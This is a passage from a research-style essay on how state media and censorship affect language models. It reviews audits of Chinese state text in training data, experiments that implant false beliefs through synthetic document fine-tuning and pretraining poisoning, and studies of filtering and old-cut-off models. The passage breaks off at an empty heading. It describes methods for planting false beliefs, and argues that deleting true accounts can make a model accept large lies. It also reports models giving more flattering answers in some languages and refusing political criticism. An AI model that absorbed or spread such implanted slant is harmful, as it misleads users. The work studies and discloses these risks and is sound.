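The researchers first looked for Chinese state text in CulturaX, an open training corpus with 189.5 million Chinese-language documents. They compared each document with scripted news articles and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Party's study app. They split the texts into five-word sequences and gave each pair of texts a similarity score between 0 and 1, counting 0.2 or more as a match. Two articles of equal length would reach 0.2 if they shared about a fifth of their sequences, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

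About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. The rate was much higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, peaking at 24 per cent for terms connected with the Party's plenums. According to the companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, the overall rate is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio somewhat overstates the gap, because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site. Even if copies elsewhere tripled Wikipedia's share, state text would outnumber it by more than ten to one.

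Li and colleagues report a much lower figure for Chinese, 0.2 per cent. They used a different corpus and counted pages on state media websites, while Waight and colleagues counted state phrasing on any website, so reposts probably account for a good part of the gap. Neither count measures propaganda exactly, since a critic who quotes an official article at length would also produce a match. The counts also can't include articles that nobody wrote because of censorship.

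Commercial developers might have removed this material before training. To check, Waight and colleagues took 1,000 phrases distinctive of state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text, and asked five OpenAI and Anthropic models to complete each phrase from its first half. The models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of the state phrases, at least as often as they completed the general ones. The test was fairly lenient, though equally so for both kinds of phrase. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a completion counted if its edit distance from the original was below 0.4, which means roughly that fewer than 40 per cent of its characters needed changing. The result is good evidence that the models were trained on state text or copies of it, but not that they accept its claims.

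The third study tested cause and effect. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, and continued its pretraining on scripted news, on other state-controlled news, or on ordinary Chinese web text. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, a report for *Fortune*, explains that the researchers picked this model because it had been trained on little or no Chinese state media. They then compared each further-trained model's answers about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics with those of a version without the extra pretraining, using GPT-4o to judge which answer was more favourable.

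After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the government nearly 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese, where 50 per cent would mean no change. Other state news had a smaller effect, and ordinary web text had the smallest. Because ordinary web text also moved answers in the government's favour, part of the shift comes from training on more Chinese text. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

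With more training, the model's answers changed markedly. Good Authority quotes its answers, in Chinese, to the question of whether China is an autocracy. Before the training, the answer described China as an autocratic country with power concentrated in the central government. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it described China as a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy".

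Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on their models, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers in Chinese and English. If a model has learned from Chinese state text, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese. They asked commercial models 828 political questions in both languages. Nine people, who didn't know which language had produced which answer, compared GPT-3.5's answers and found the Chinese one more favourable in 75.3 per cent of the comparisons about China. For other countries the figure was 52.8 per cent, according to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the paper. If Chinese answers were just politer in general, the figure for other countries would have been high too.

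When language models judged the answers, the Chinese answer was rated more favourable from 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Because its own questions might have happened to bring out the difference, the team repeated the test with 822 political queries that real users had sent to ChatGPT. The Chinese answer was still more favourable about 75 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and 68 per cent for GPT-4o.

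The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the local-language answer was more favourable 75 per cent of the time in countries with the worst press freedom and 54 per cent of the time in those with the best.

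### How strong is the evidence?

The 37-country result is a correlation, and other factors could explain it. Countries without a free press also differ from the rest in wealth and in how much text their languages have online. Using English as the baseline could also contribute. English-language writing about Turkmenistan is presumably much more critical than anything published there, so a gap would appear even if the Turkmen text were neutral. In Norway, the local and foreign press can both criticise the government, so you'd expect little difference.

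A model might also adapt its answers to who the user seems to be. Someone who writes in Chinese is more likely to live in China, and developers train models to suit their users. Some evidence suggests that caution about local laws affects models even when the language doesn't change. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which asked ten commercial models in English, from Australia, to write political criticism. Osmonbekov reports that the models refused an average of 34 per cent of requests for countries that restrict political speech and 14 per cent for freer ones. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to write flyers against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. The board couldn't determine what caused the overall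 pattern, but refusals like these seem more likely to come from post-training than from propaganda in the training text.

The pretraining experiment addresses these worries because the researchers changed only the text. Its weakness is that it doesn't resemble the way companies train models. It used Llama 2, a 2023 model with limited Chinese. Good Authority also acknowledges that models are influenced more by documents they were trained on recently, and in this experiment the state articles came last and all together. In ordinary pretraining they would be scattered among billions of other pages, though a commercial model may be trained on millions of them rather than 6,400. The experiment establishes that state text can push a model's answers in the government's favour, but the 80 per cent figure is a poor guide to how far it has pushed any commercial model.

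Together, the studies are persuasive evidence that state media have biased these models. State media text is in an open corpus, commercial models can recite it, adding more of it has the expected effect, and the language gap appears for China but not for most other subjects.

### Slant or false belief?

In both the experiment and the audits, the judges decided which of two answers reflected more positively on a leader, country or institution, so the results concern tone. An answer can be the more positive one without containing a false statement. ABC News gives a typical example, in which the Chinese-language answer is kinder to the government but also true. ChatGPT replied that China isn't generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'" when asked in Chinese.

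The retrained Llama's claim that China is a democracy comes closer to a false belief. The claim reversed the model's earlier answer and is false on most ordinary meanings of "democracy". But the dispute is largely about what the word means, and the Party has its own definition. The experiment also didn't test whether the model kept to the claim when challenged or used it in reasoning elsewhere. A model that had only learned to write in the style of a Party newspaper might give the same answer.

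Li and colleagues tested something closer to a question of fact. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and let the models consult state media articles before answering. Compared with answers given without the articles, the models' answers agreed with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 settings and more often in only two. Because the models could consult the articles, this shows how they use a source, not what they learned in training. Ownership of a disputed territory is also a strange test of truth, since the dispute is often about which facts should determine ownership.

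None of these studies shows that state media have given a model a false belief about an event, such as that nobody died in June 1989. Experiments that implant specific false claims can test whether training text can do this.

### What happened with newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and companies had essentially retired the models in it by the time it appeared, so Waight and colleagues repeated the audits on models from 2026. *Model Audit* covers nine of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. As in the original audits, every model was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* finds the same relationship with press freedom as before.

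The newer models also completed more of the state media phrases. This isn't surprising, since larger models generally memorise more, but some of the rise may come from changes to the test. The new models could write up to four times as much text as the old ones and were told to continue the phrase without comment. The scoring also changed, to look for the phrase anywhere in the reply, but this applied to both generations.

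The audits also switched to a panel of six models from several companies for most of the judging, which is an improvement on having GPT-4o judge the GPT models and Claude judge the Claude models. The team also dropped every question that a model refused in either language. In the 37-country test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent of questions, compared with only 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. If a model refuses mainly where its answer would have been critical, the remaining answers give an incomplete picture of it.

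A bigger problem with comparing languages is that the test would find no gap if a state had thoroughly shaped a model in every language. DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers about China were already strongly favourable, and described the country's political system with the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy". Its Chinese answer was therefore judged more favourable than its English one only 59 per cent of the time, which makes it look like one of the least slanted models. *Cross-Model Audit* instead compares different models in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

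The pretraining experiment has had no such update and still relies on Llama 2. It's the part of the work that most needs repeating, because it's unclear whether 6,400 articles would have much less effect on a newer model that already contains a lot of information about Chinese politics.

### What a state can't easily control

Chinese developers need foreign text to build models that write good code and handle English. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* describes Qwen's training data as 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Chinese, English and other languages, along with code and mathematics. The Chinese standard calls for foreign data to be mixed with domestic data but does not set the proportion. English keyword lists should catch an encyclopedia article about June 1989, but they are less likely to catch every memoir or diplomatic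 history that mentions it in passing.

What a model learns in one language can also affect its answers in another. Waight and colleagues found that Chinese state text changed answers in Japanese, and there's no obvious reason why this effect should only favour the state. If a Chinese model was trained on an accurate account in English, it may be able to use some of that information when answering in Chinese, though its developer may have trained it not to.

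Developers also train on text that other models have written, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' output. The standard requires developers who fine-tune on AI-generated text to record which company's model and which version produced it, and to check for false information that might mislead their own model. It doesn't exclude text from foreign models. A filter can remove answers about forbidden subjects, but passing assumptions in answers about other subjects are harder to filter out.

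The language of the borrowed text matters because American models already describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. A model trained on their Chinese answers will absorb some of the official slant along with the outside knowledge.

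## Can false documents make a model believe what they say?

False documents can make a model believe what they say, at least when the claim is plausible. Researchers have generated thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true and trained a finished model on them. The resulting model reasons from the claim and defends it in an argument. The method works much less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge about the world. The state media studies showed that official text can change a model's tone, but these experiments come closer to showing that text can make a model sincerely mistaken. They differ from a state's control of a corpus in some ways that probably make the state's job easier and others that probably make it harder.

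### How researchers implant a false claim

The method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which AI safety researchers use to build test models with known false beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how deep those beliefs go. For each claim, they did the following:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
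2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents of each type, write them and revise them.
3. Put a short tag at the start of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without this step, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Train the model to predict this text, as in pretraining.

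Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model from Meta with 70 billion weights. For each claim, the researchers trained a separate copy on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, and generating a full set cost around $80. The 24 claims fell into four classes:

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | In December 2024 the Assad regime quickly crushed an uprising |
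| Events before it ends | 5 | In 2022 Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Western intelligence agencies made up the Berlin Wall, and the physical wall dates from late 1989 |

In reality the Assad regime fell and Kansas voters rejected the amendment.

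### Does the model use the claim?

Slocum and colleagues studied whether an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining, a property they call belief depth. A model will repeat a sentence it has merely memorised, so they tested whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps it under scrutiny, and represents it in its activations as it represents known truths. This is close to the working definition of belief used so far, but adds a check on the model's activations.

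To test whether the models would use a false claim, the researchers gave them tasks that depended on the claim but didn't state it. One false claim was that bakers set their ovens to 450°F for cakes, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model trained on this claim to write code for a smart oven, give safety advice for commercial kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Another language model then judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

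The fine-tuned models used the implanted claims consistently, except for some of the egregious ones. Some claims also affected answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but the models were just as likely to give the false account when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

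The results for events after the cutoff are less impressive than they look. Most of the false versions said that a surprising real event hadn't happened, so the unaltered model's answers often matched them too.

### Does it keep the claim under pressure?

Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". This instruction only slightly reduced the fine-tuned models' belief in the false claims. When asked about Kansas, the fine-tuned model still replied that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent and cited "verified information".

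The researchers also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The fine-tuned models mostly kept defending the claim and often tried to persuade their opponent that it was true. In the published Kansas debate, the opponent questioned the story's logic, asking how so narrow a vote could change the law so quickly, but never mentioned that voters had rejected the amendment. A well-informed person would have posed a stronger challenge.

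The researchers also implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before it answers, and used four methods to make it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the methods consistently weakened the false beliefs. Once the model had settled on an answer in its reasoning, it switched in 10 per cent of cases or fewer, and on the plausible claims it usually switched from the true answer to the false one. One explanation is that models are trained to reason about maths and code, which gives them little practice at questioning their own beliefs. Training them to do so might produce a different result.

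The models gave up the implanted claim much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed true account. But the same search tool could also lead the unaltered model to accept the false claim, to a similar extent for most classes. The models seem to defer to whatever an authoritative source presents, so web search would correct a false belief only if the results were accurate. In a country that censors its search engines, it might well reinforce the belief.

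To check whether the fine-tuned models were only pretending, the researchers told an unaltered model to pretend that a claim was true. It pretended well on direct questions, but mostly stopped when told to scrutinise its answers and in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm. The fine-tuned models generally kept to the false claim, which is decent evidence that they were not pretending. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), however, argues that implanted beliefs still raise the usual worries about role-play and sensitivity to context, which make it hard to check what a model believes.

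### What is going on inside the model?

The researchers trained a truth probe on ordinary statements and applied it to the implanted ones. The probe generally classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except in the most egregious cases.

That is weaker evidence of belief than it sounds, because the probe gave similar readings for models that had only received a persuasive prompt, and those models often abandoned the claim when challenged. An ordinary probe can evidently classify a claim as true even when the model will later abandon it, which supports the worry that probes pick up what is presented as true in the surrounding text.

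Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a harder test, which they call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained it further. Then they trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe should have detected any consistent difference in the activations between implanted falsehoods and truths.

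The probe detected most of the false claims, but it missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The model therefore represented those falsehoods in a way that the probe couldn't distinguish from real knowledge. Even where the probe succeeded, the model may still have believed the claim, because the probe may have partly relied on the wording of the synthetic documents, which used words like "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web text.

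### Prompting and direct editing

Slocum and colleagues compared fine-tuning with two methods that take less computing. For prompting, they wrote 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions for each claim and kept the best one. Prompted models used the claim in related tasks about as well as fine-tuned ones, but gave it up when challenged. For example, when told to answer from what it really believed, the prompted model immediately and correctly said that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment.

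Direct editing is an attempt to find where a model's weights store a fact and overwrite it there. The edited models often learned one piece of the false story without the rest, and rarely used it in other tasks. Making many more edits didn't reliably help. These methods suit one-line changes, such as which city is a country's capital, but a political narrative has too many connected parts for them.

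Prompting currently fails to make models believe false facts, but training may change that. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of facts. Before each document, they put the fact it was about inside a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. A readout of the model's activations gave no sign that it was treating these facts as false.

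The beliefs were shallower than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. The models backed down more often when a user said twice that reliable sources disagreed. The most egregious false facts also remained hard to implant. Sutradhar and Roger tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt, but they warn that this may have taught it to omit its source without strengthening its belief in the fact. Their models were small, with 7 to 27 billion weights. If the method worked on larger ones, a company could give the same model an official account for users in one country and a different account elsewhere, without retraining it.

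### Why plausibility matters

The main limit on synthetic document fine-tuning was how plausible the claim was to the model before fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues measured this by giving the original model multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it assigned to the false answer. That probability explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of their tests.

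Models did not consistently accept claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. It's hard to say what that model believes, because it used the law while still having the knowledge to reject it.

Implausible claims also needed more text. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and plausible claims needed no more variety than that. For one egregious claim, about how programmers label their code, belief fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the researchers used repeated passes over 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 different ones.

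There is little sign so far that more capable models are better at recognizing false documents as false. Among models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger ones believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. Training the models beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique also made no difference. But today's best models are far more capable than these, and Sutradhar and Roger suggest that stronger prior knowledge could make beliefs harder to implant.

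### Labelling the documents as false

Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document, saying that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. Another version of the warning also listed which parts were untrue, and one said that the document came from "Makebelievistan".

The notices reduced the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the rest. When the researchers asked whether such a document could be trusted, the model easily identified it as untrustworthy, but it didn't seem to use this ability while learning from the text.

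Only one setup prevented false beliefs in every class. In that setup, the researchers turned the documents into chats and told the model, during training, to pretend that the false account was true. The model seems to have learned a role, and it went back to the truth when the instruction was removed. If developers include state media in a corpus for completeness, adding a line that identifies it as propaganda may not stop the model from absorbing its claims.

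### What this suggests about state narratives

Nobody in these studies implanted a real government's account of a real event, so we can only infer how the results apply to state narratives. The most natural inference is that a state will find small lies easier to implant than large ones. If a model has already learned that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, a false death toll of 200 or a false claim that foreign agents organised the protests would conflict with little else it has learned, while the claim that nobody died would conflict with a great deal, much as the Berlin Wall claim did.

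But plausibility depends on what else is in the training data. If censors had removed every account of the killings before pretraining, "nobody died" would contradict almost nothing in the corpus. It would then be more like the claims about events after the cutoff, which the adversarial probe never detected. So a state that can delete the record may be able to make a model believe a very large lie, while one that can only add text to the open web is probably limited to smaller ones.

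When Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, belief barely changed. That counts against the hope that models will discount official sources, though no source in the experiment had a record of being wrong, and a model would need such a record to learn distrust. Models believed the claims more when the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly. Governments often fail to produce such documents, as the Chinese government's shifting accounts of 1989 show.

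The variety of the documents also mattered. When asked directly, a model trained on paraphrases of a single text repeated the claim as readily as one trained on varied documents, but it used the claim much less in other reasoning. Scripted news is similarly repetitive, so by itself it may produce models that can recite the official line without relying on it. A state that also controls textbooks, encyclopedias and court reports would be better able to change how a model reasons.

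### How far does the comparison hold?

These researchers trained already finished models on the false documents last, which probably exaggerates the documents' effect, as in the Llama 2 experiment on state media. Late, concentrated training also leaves traces in a model's activations, where Slocum and colleagues could detect the implanted subject even while the model processed unrelated web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies such traces in models with some of the same false beliefs, and reports that attempts to reduce the traces also affected how strongly the models held the beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger found that implanting a single fact made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. A belief from ordinary pretraining might therefore be harder to detect than an implanted one, and might do less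 damage to the rest of what the model knows.

The synthetic documents also faced no opposition, because the researchers added no text defending the truth. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, supplied some. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models on a mixture of true and false statements about 52 simple facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the proportion that was false:

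| Share of false statements | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55% |

When the text was split evenly between the true and false versions, the models favored the true one, presumably because they had learned it in their original pretraining. They favored the false version only when it dominated the text.

If the ratio of false to true accounts is what matters, deleting true accounts is much more efficient than publishing false ones. Suppose a corpus has ten true pages about an event and ten false ones. Deleting nine of the true pages makes the remaining pages 91 per cent false. The state would have to publish 90 more false pages to reach the same share.

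Churina and colleagues found that concrete, familiar facts shifted more than specialised ones. This doesn't fit the plausibility explanation very well, since you would expect familiar facts to be the most firmly established. Their false claims were single wrong answers, and a single answer may be easier to replace than a whole account of an event. A well-known fact may still be easy to change unless the model has also connected it to many others.

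### False claims in pretraining itself

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They replaced 0.1 per cent of the text, at random points, with invented conversations, some of which made false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas. They then gave the models standard post-training with clean data.

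On questions that weren't in the training text, the altered models favoured the wrong answer more often than unaltered ones. After post-training, the largest model told a user that Texas was slightly smaller than California and invented areas for both states. Since the ordinary web text presumably included the correct sizes, this suggests that models can learn false claims during pretraining even when the data also contains the truth, and that ordinary post-training doesn't remove them.

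The 0.1 per cent share isn't really comparable with the 1.64 per cent of Chinese documents that matched state media text, because state media text covers thousands of subjects. Zhang and colleagues divided their 0.1 per cent, or 100 million tokens, among at most 100 comparisons, so each got at least a million tokens. That's about the minimum that synthetic document fine-tuning needed. Few official claims about a single event are likely to get that much text, apart from those a government repeats for years.

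The experiment also didn't test belief depth. It measured which of two answers a model gave a higher probability, not whether the model reasoned from the falsehood or defended it. The training runs were only about 5 per cent as long as a full one. A much more informative experiment would remove the true account of an event from pretraining, replace it with an official one, and then run all the tests of belief depth.

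### Repeating a falsehood and acting on it

Training on false statements can change a model's direct answers much more than its beliefs. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on short statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital between 95.8 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers then had a simple program pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

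Part of that gap comes from the game, which is designed to tolerate a wrong answer. The gap also fits the finding about variety, since a thousand near-identical statements taught the models what to say about France but had little effect on how they used the information.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on either the posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. After the false posts, 15 of 36 answers said police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Most of the prompts that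 produced these answers hadn't mentioned arson.

The model often retained the story without the number. When the researchers used the correct figure of 24 and kept only the misleading wording about arrests, the model still learned to talk about arrests. This suggests that a model trained on a state's false documents may lose a false casualty figure sooner than a false account of who was to blame, and that it can learn the false account even when every number in it is correct.

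## Can a model work out what its training text leaves out?

A model can sometimes work out a fact that its training text omits, if the rest of the text contains enough clues and the model is good at combining them. If there are few clues to an event, deleting every mention of it will probably keep the model ignorant. Omission differs from the false documents in the implanting experiments, which gave the model a specific claim to learn. A model that has read no mention of an event may have no belief about it, conclude that it never happened, or recover part of the truth from clues.

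### What silence should tell a model

Suppose a model's training text never mentions an event that almost every history of the period would mention, such as soldiers killing protesters in a capital city. How likely the model should think it is that the event happened depends on how complete it thinks the text is.

Let H mean that the event happened and S that the text is silent about it. By Bayes' rule,

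odds of H after seeing S = odds of H before × Pr(S | H) / Pr(S | not H).

Odds of x correspond to a probability of x / (1 + x), so odds of 1 mean 50 per cent. The example makes four assumptions:

- The model starts at even odds.
- If the event didn't happen, nobody writes about it, so Pr(S | not H) = 1.
- If it happened and nobody censored it, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every source still failed to mention it.
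- If censors act, they remove every mention.

A model that treats the text as complete does not account for censorship, so for that model Pr(S | H) = 0.001. The odds that anything happened become 1 × 0.001 = 0.001, which is a probability of about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose the model gives a 30 per cent chance that censors would remove all reports of such an event. Then Pr(S | H) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 0.3. The odds that the event happened become 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the probability is 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23 per cent.

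Under these assumptions, silence can never make the event seem more likely than it did at the start. Even a model that was certain of censorship would stay at 50 per cent, so it would need other evidence to conclude that the event happened. A conspicuous gap could provide it, for example if the text included news from Beijing for every day of 1989 except three in June. Such a gap would be much more likely if something had happened on those days.

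With the event's probability at 23 per cent, the model's best guess is still that it didn't happen. If the model has to answer yes or no, "no" is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, even though the model has allowed for censorship. A better answer would be "I don't know, and my sources may be incomplete."

*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) calls it "over-closure" when a model treats something's absence from an incomplete source as proof that it doesn't exist. The benchmark includes pairs of questions with the same observed facts, but only one question in each pair has a text that covers everything relevant. Training text rarely states how complete it is, so a model would have to learn from other evidence that its sources suppress certain events. That may be possible, since Evans's primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026) lists research suggesting that models absorb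 claims more readily from reliable sources. But a state that censors an event will often censor discussion of the censorship as well.

Nothing in pretraining makes a model work out what its training text leaves out. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting the text it is given, so an event that never appears in that text has no direct effect on its weights. By default, the model probably remains uninformed and considers the event only when a user asks about it.

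### Experiments that withhold a subject

The main evidence on deleting text comes from AI safety research, where developers want models that don't know how to make weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) withheld biology that could help someone make a bioweapon. They used a language model to extract a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in a shorter final stage. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained.

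On one test of the withheld biology, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of relevant papers over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models were still resistant to this training, whereas other researchers' attempts to suppress knowledge in a finished model typically fail within several hundred steps.

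Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to give the filtered models the missing knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a topic. This suggests that training a copy of a model on unrelated text could help show whether the model is suppressing knowledge or never learned it. If the knowledge returns, the model had it all along, but if it doesn't, the model may either lack the knowledge or have a more durable form of suppression.

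The filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Likewise, a model that hadn't learned about June 1989 in training could answer a question about it if a search returned an accurate article.

The filtered models' resistance to relearning probably doesn't carry over to a single historical event. Bioweapons research is a large technical field, while one sentence can state that soldiers killed protesters. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a few thousand documents were usually enough to implant a plausible claim. I expect a model's ignorance of the event to last through training that never mentions it, but not through a deliberate effort to teach it.

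O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the withheld biology. These gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often improved the filtered models' scores on the real biology. The researchers suspect this happened because they rewrote each document separately, so the model never saw a coherent false account. Filtering doesn't require one.

### Does the model know that something is missing?

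*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases within them. When only the words and phrases were removed, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

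The filtered models usually tried to answer medical questions, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. But their activations distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model's. Rathi and Radford then trained the models to decline medical questions. The model whose training text had the medical words removed declined new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not decline questions on other subjects notably more often.

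A model can learn to decline questions about a field it wasn't trained on. Rathi and Radford think it does so by distinguishing words it was trained on from words it wasn't. This would help less with a censored event, because the words "soldiers", "Beijing" and "1989" would still appear in its training text. The model would have to detect that an unfamiliar claim about familiar things concerns something missing from that text.

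A model may also acquire a withheld skill from the rest of its training. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on chess, web text and other material while withholding the training signal for individual skills. A chess model that was never explicitly trained to respond to check ranked the legal responses almost as well as one that was. When the withheld data was restored, models needed only a small fraction of the data they would have needed from scratch, and that fraction fell as the models improved.

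But chess has rules that link one position to another, and history has fewer such rules. Marosi and Antal's models learned an equally difficult control rule much more slowly, presumably because the rest of their training had little bearing on it. The events of one night in Beijing are more like the control rule, unless other documents contain evidence about them.

### Models that have read only old text

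Models trained on text from before a cut-off date show what happens when the evidence really is missing. Researchers can't easily imitate such a model with a modern one. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that prompting a modern model with period prose didn't reproduce its style, and that people could still distinguish a fine-tuned model's output from authentic text. They tentatively conclude that simulating historical perspectives may require pretraining on period text.

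*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, the largest model of this kind as of April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. These answers are false, but they seem to be reasonable guesses from the training text, and nothing suggests that Talkie is hiding a truer account.

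In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models keep to their cut-offs by asking several of them about the same 1,744 historical events. Another model judged the answers. In the table, the lower figure counts only answers with the correct year, and the higher figure counts any answer that gave correct information not in the question.

| Model | Text ends | Recalled events before the cut-off | Recalled events after it |
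|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |

The models had almost no knowledge of later events, but they also failed to recall many earlier ones. If a model can't describe an event, that alone is weak evidence that someone removed it from the training text.

The few correct answers about later events seem to come from filtering mistakes rather than inference. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a serial catalogued under the year it began, which let volumes published long afterwards pass the date filter. Talkie also gives some correct details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. If The Decoder's description is right, it still expresses doubt that the war will happen, so a few leaked facts may not be enough to change a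 model's overall picture.

A Chinese example shows how difficult it is to enforce a cut-off. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on classical Chinese books and tried to exclude anything written after 1840. Liu first dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, but this method confused the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, with the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After a much more careful selection, an audit still found later material, including at least four whole books. Tests on the model itself didn't reveal this material.

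The improved model also shows how a gap in knowledge can produce a confident explanation. Both models were given the opening "The fire-wheel carriage is", which uses a nineteenth-century word for a train. The earlier model continued with "what is now called a train". The improved one explained that the carriage got its name from the force of fire, evidently working out a meaning from the words alone.

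Models with a cut-off date are an extreme case, because a text from 1930 can't contain the consequences of an event in 1939. A censored corpus usually still contains consequences of the events it leaves out, such as foreign governments reacting, officials losing their jobs, and people explaining later decisions by referring to earlier ones. Models with a cut-off date show what to expect if a state removed those consequences too.

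### Can models fit scattered clues together?

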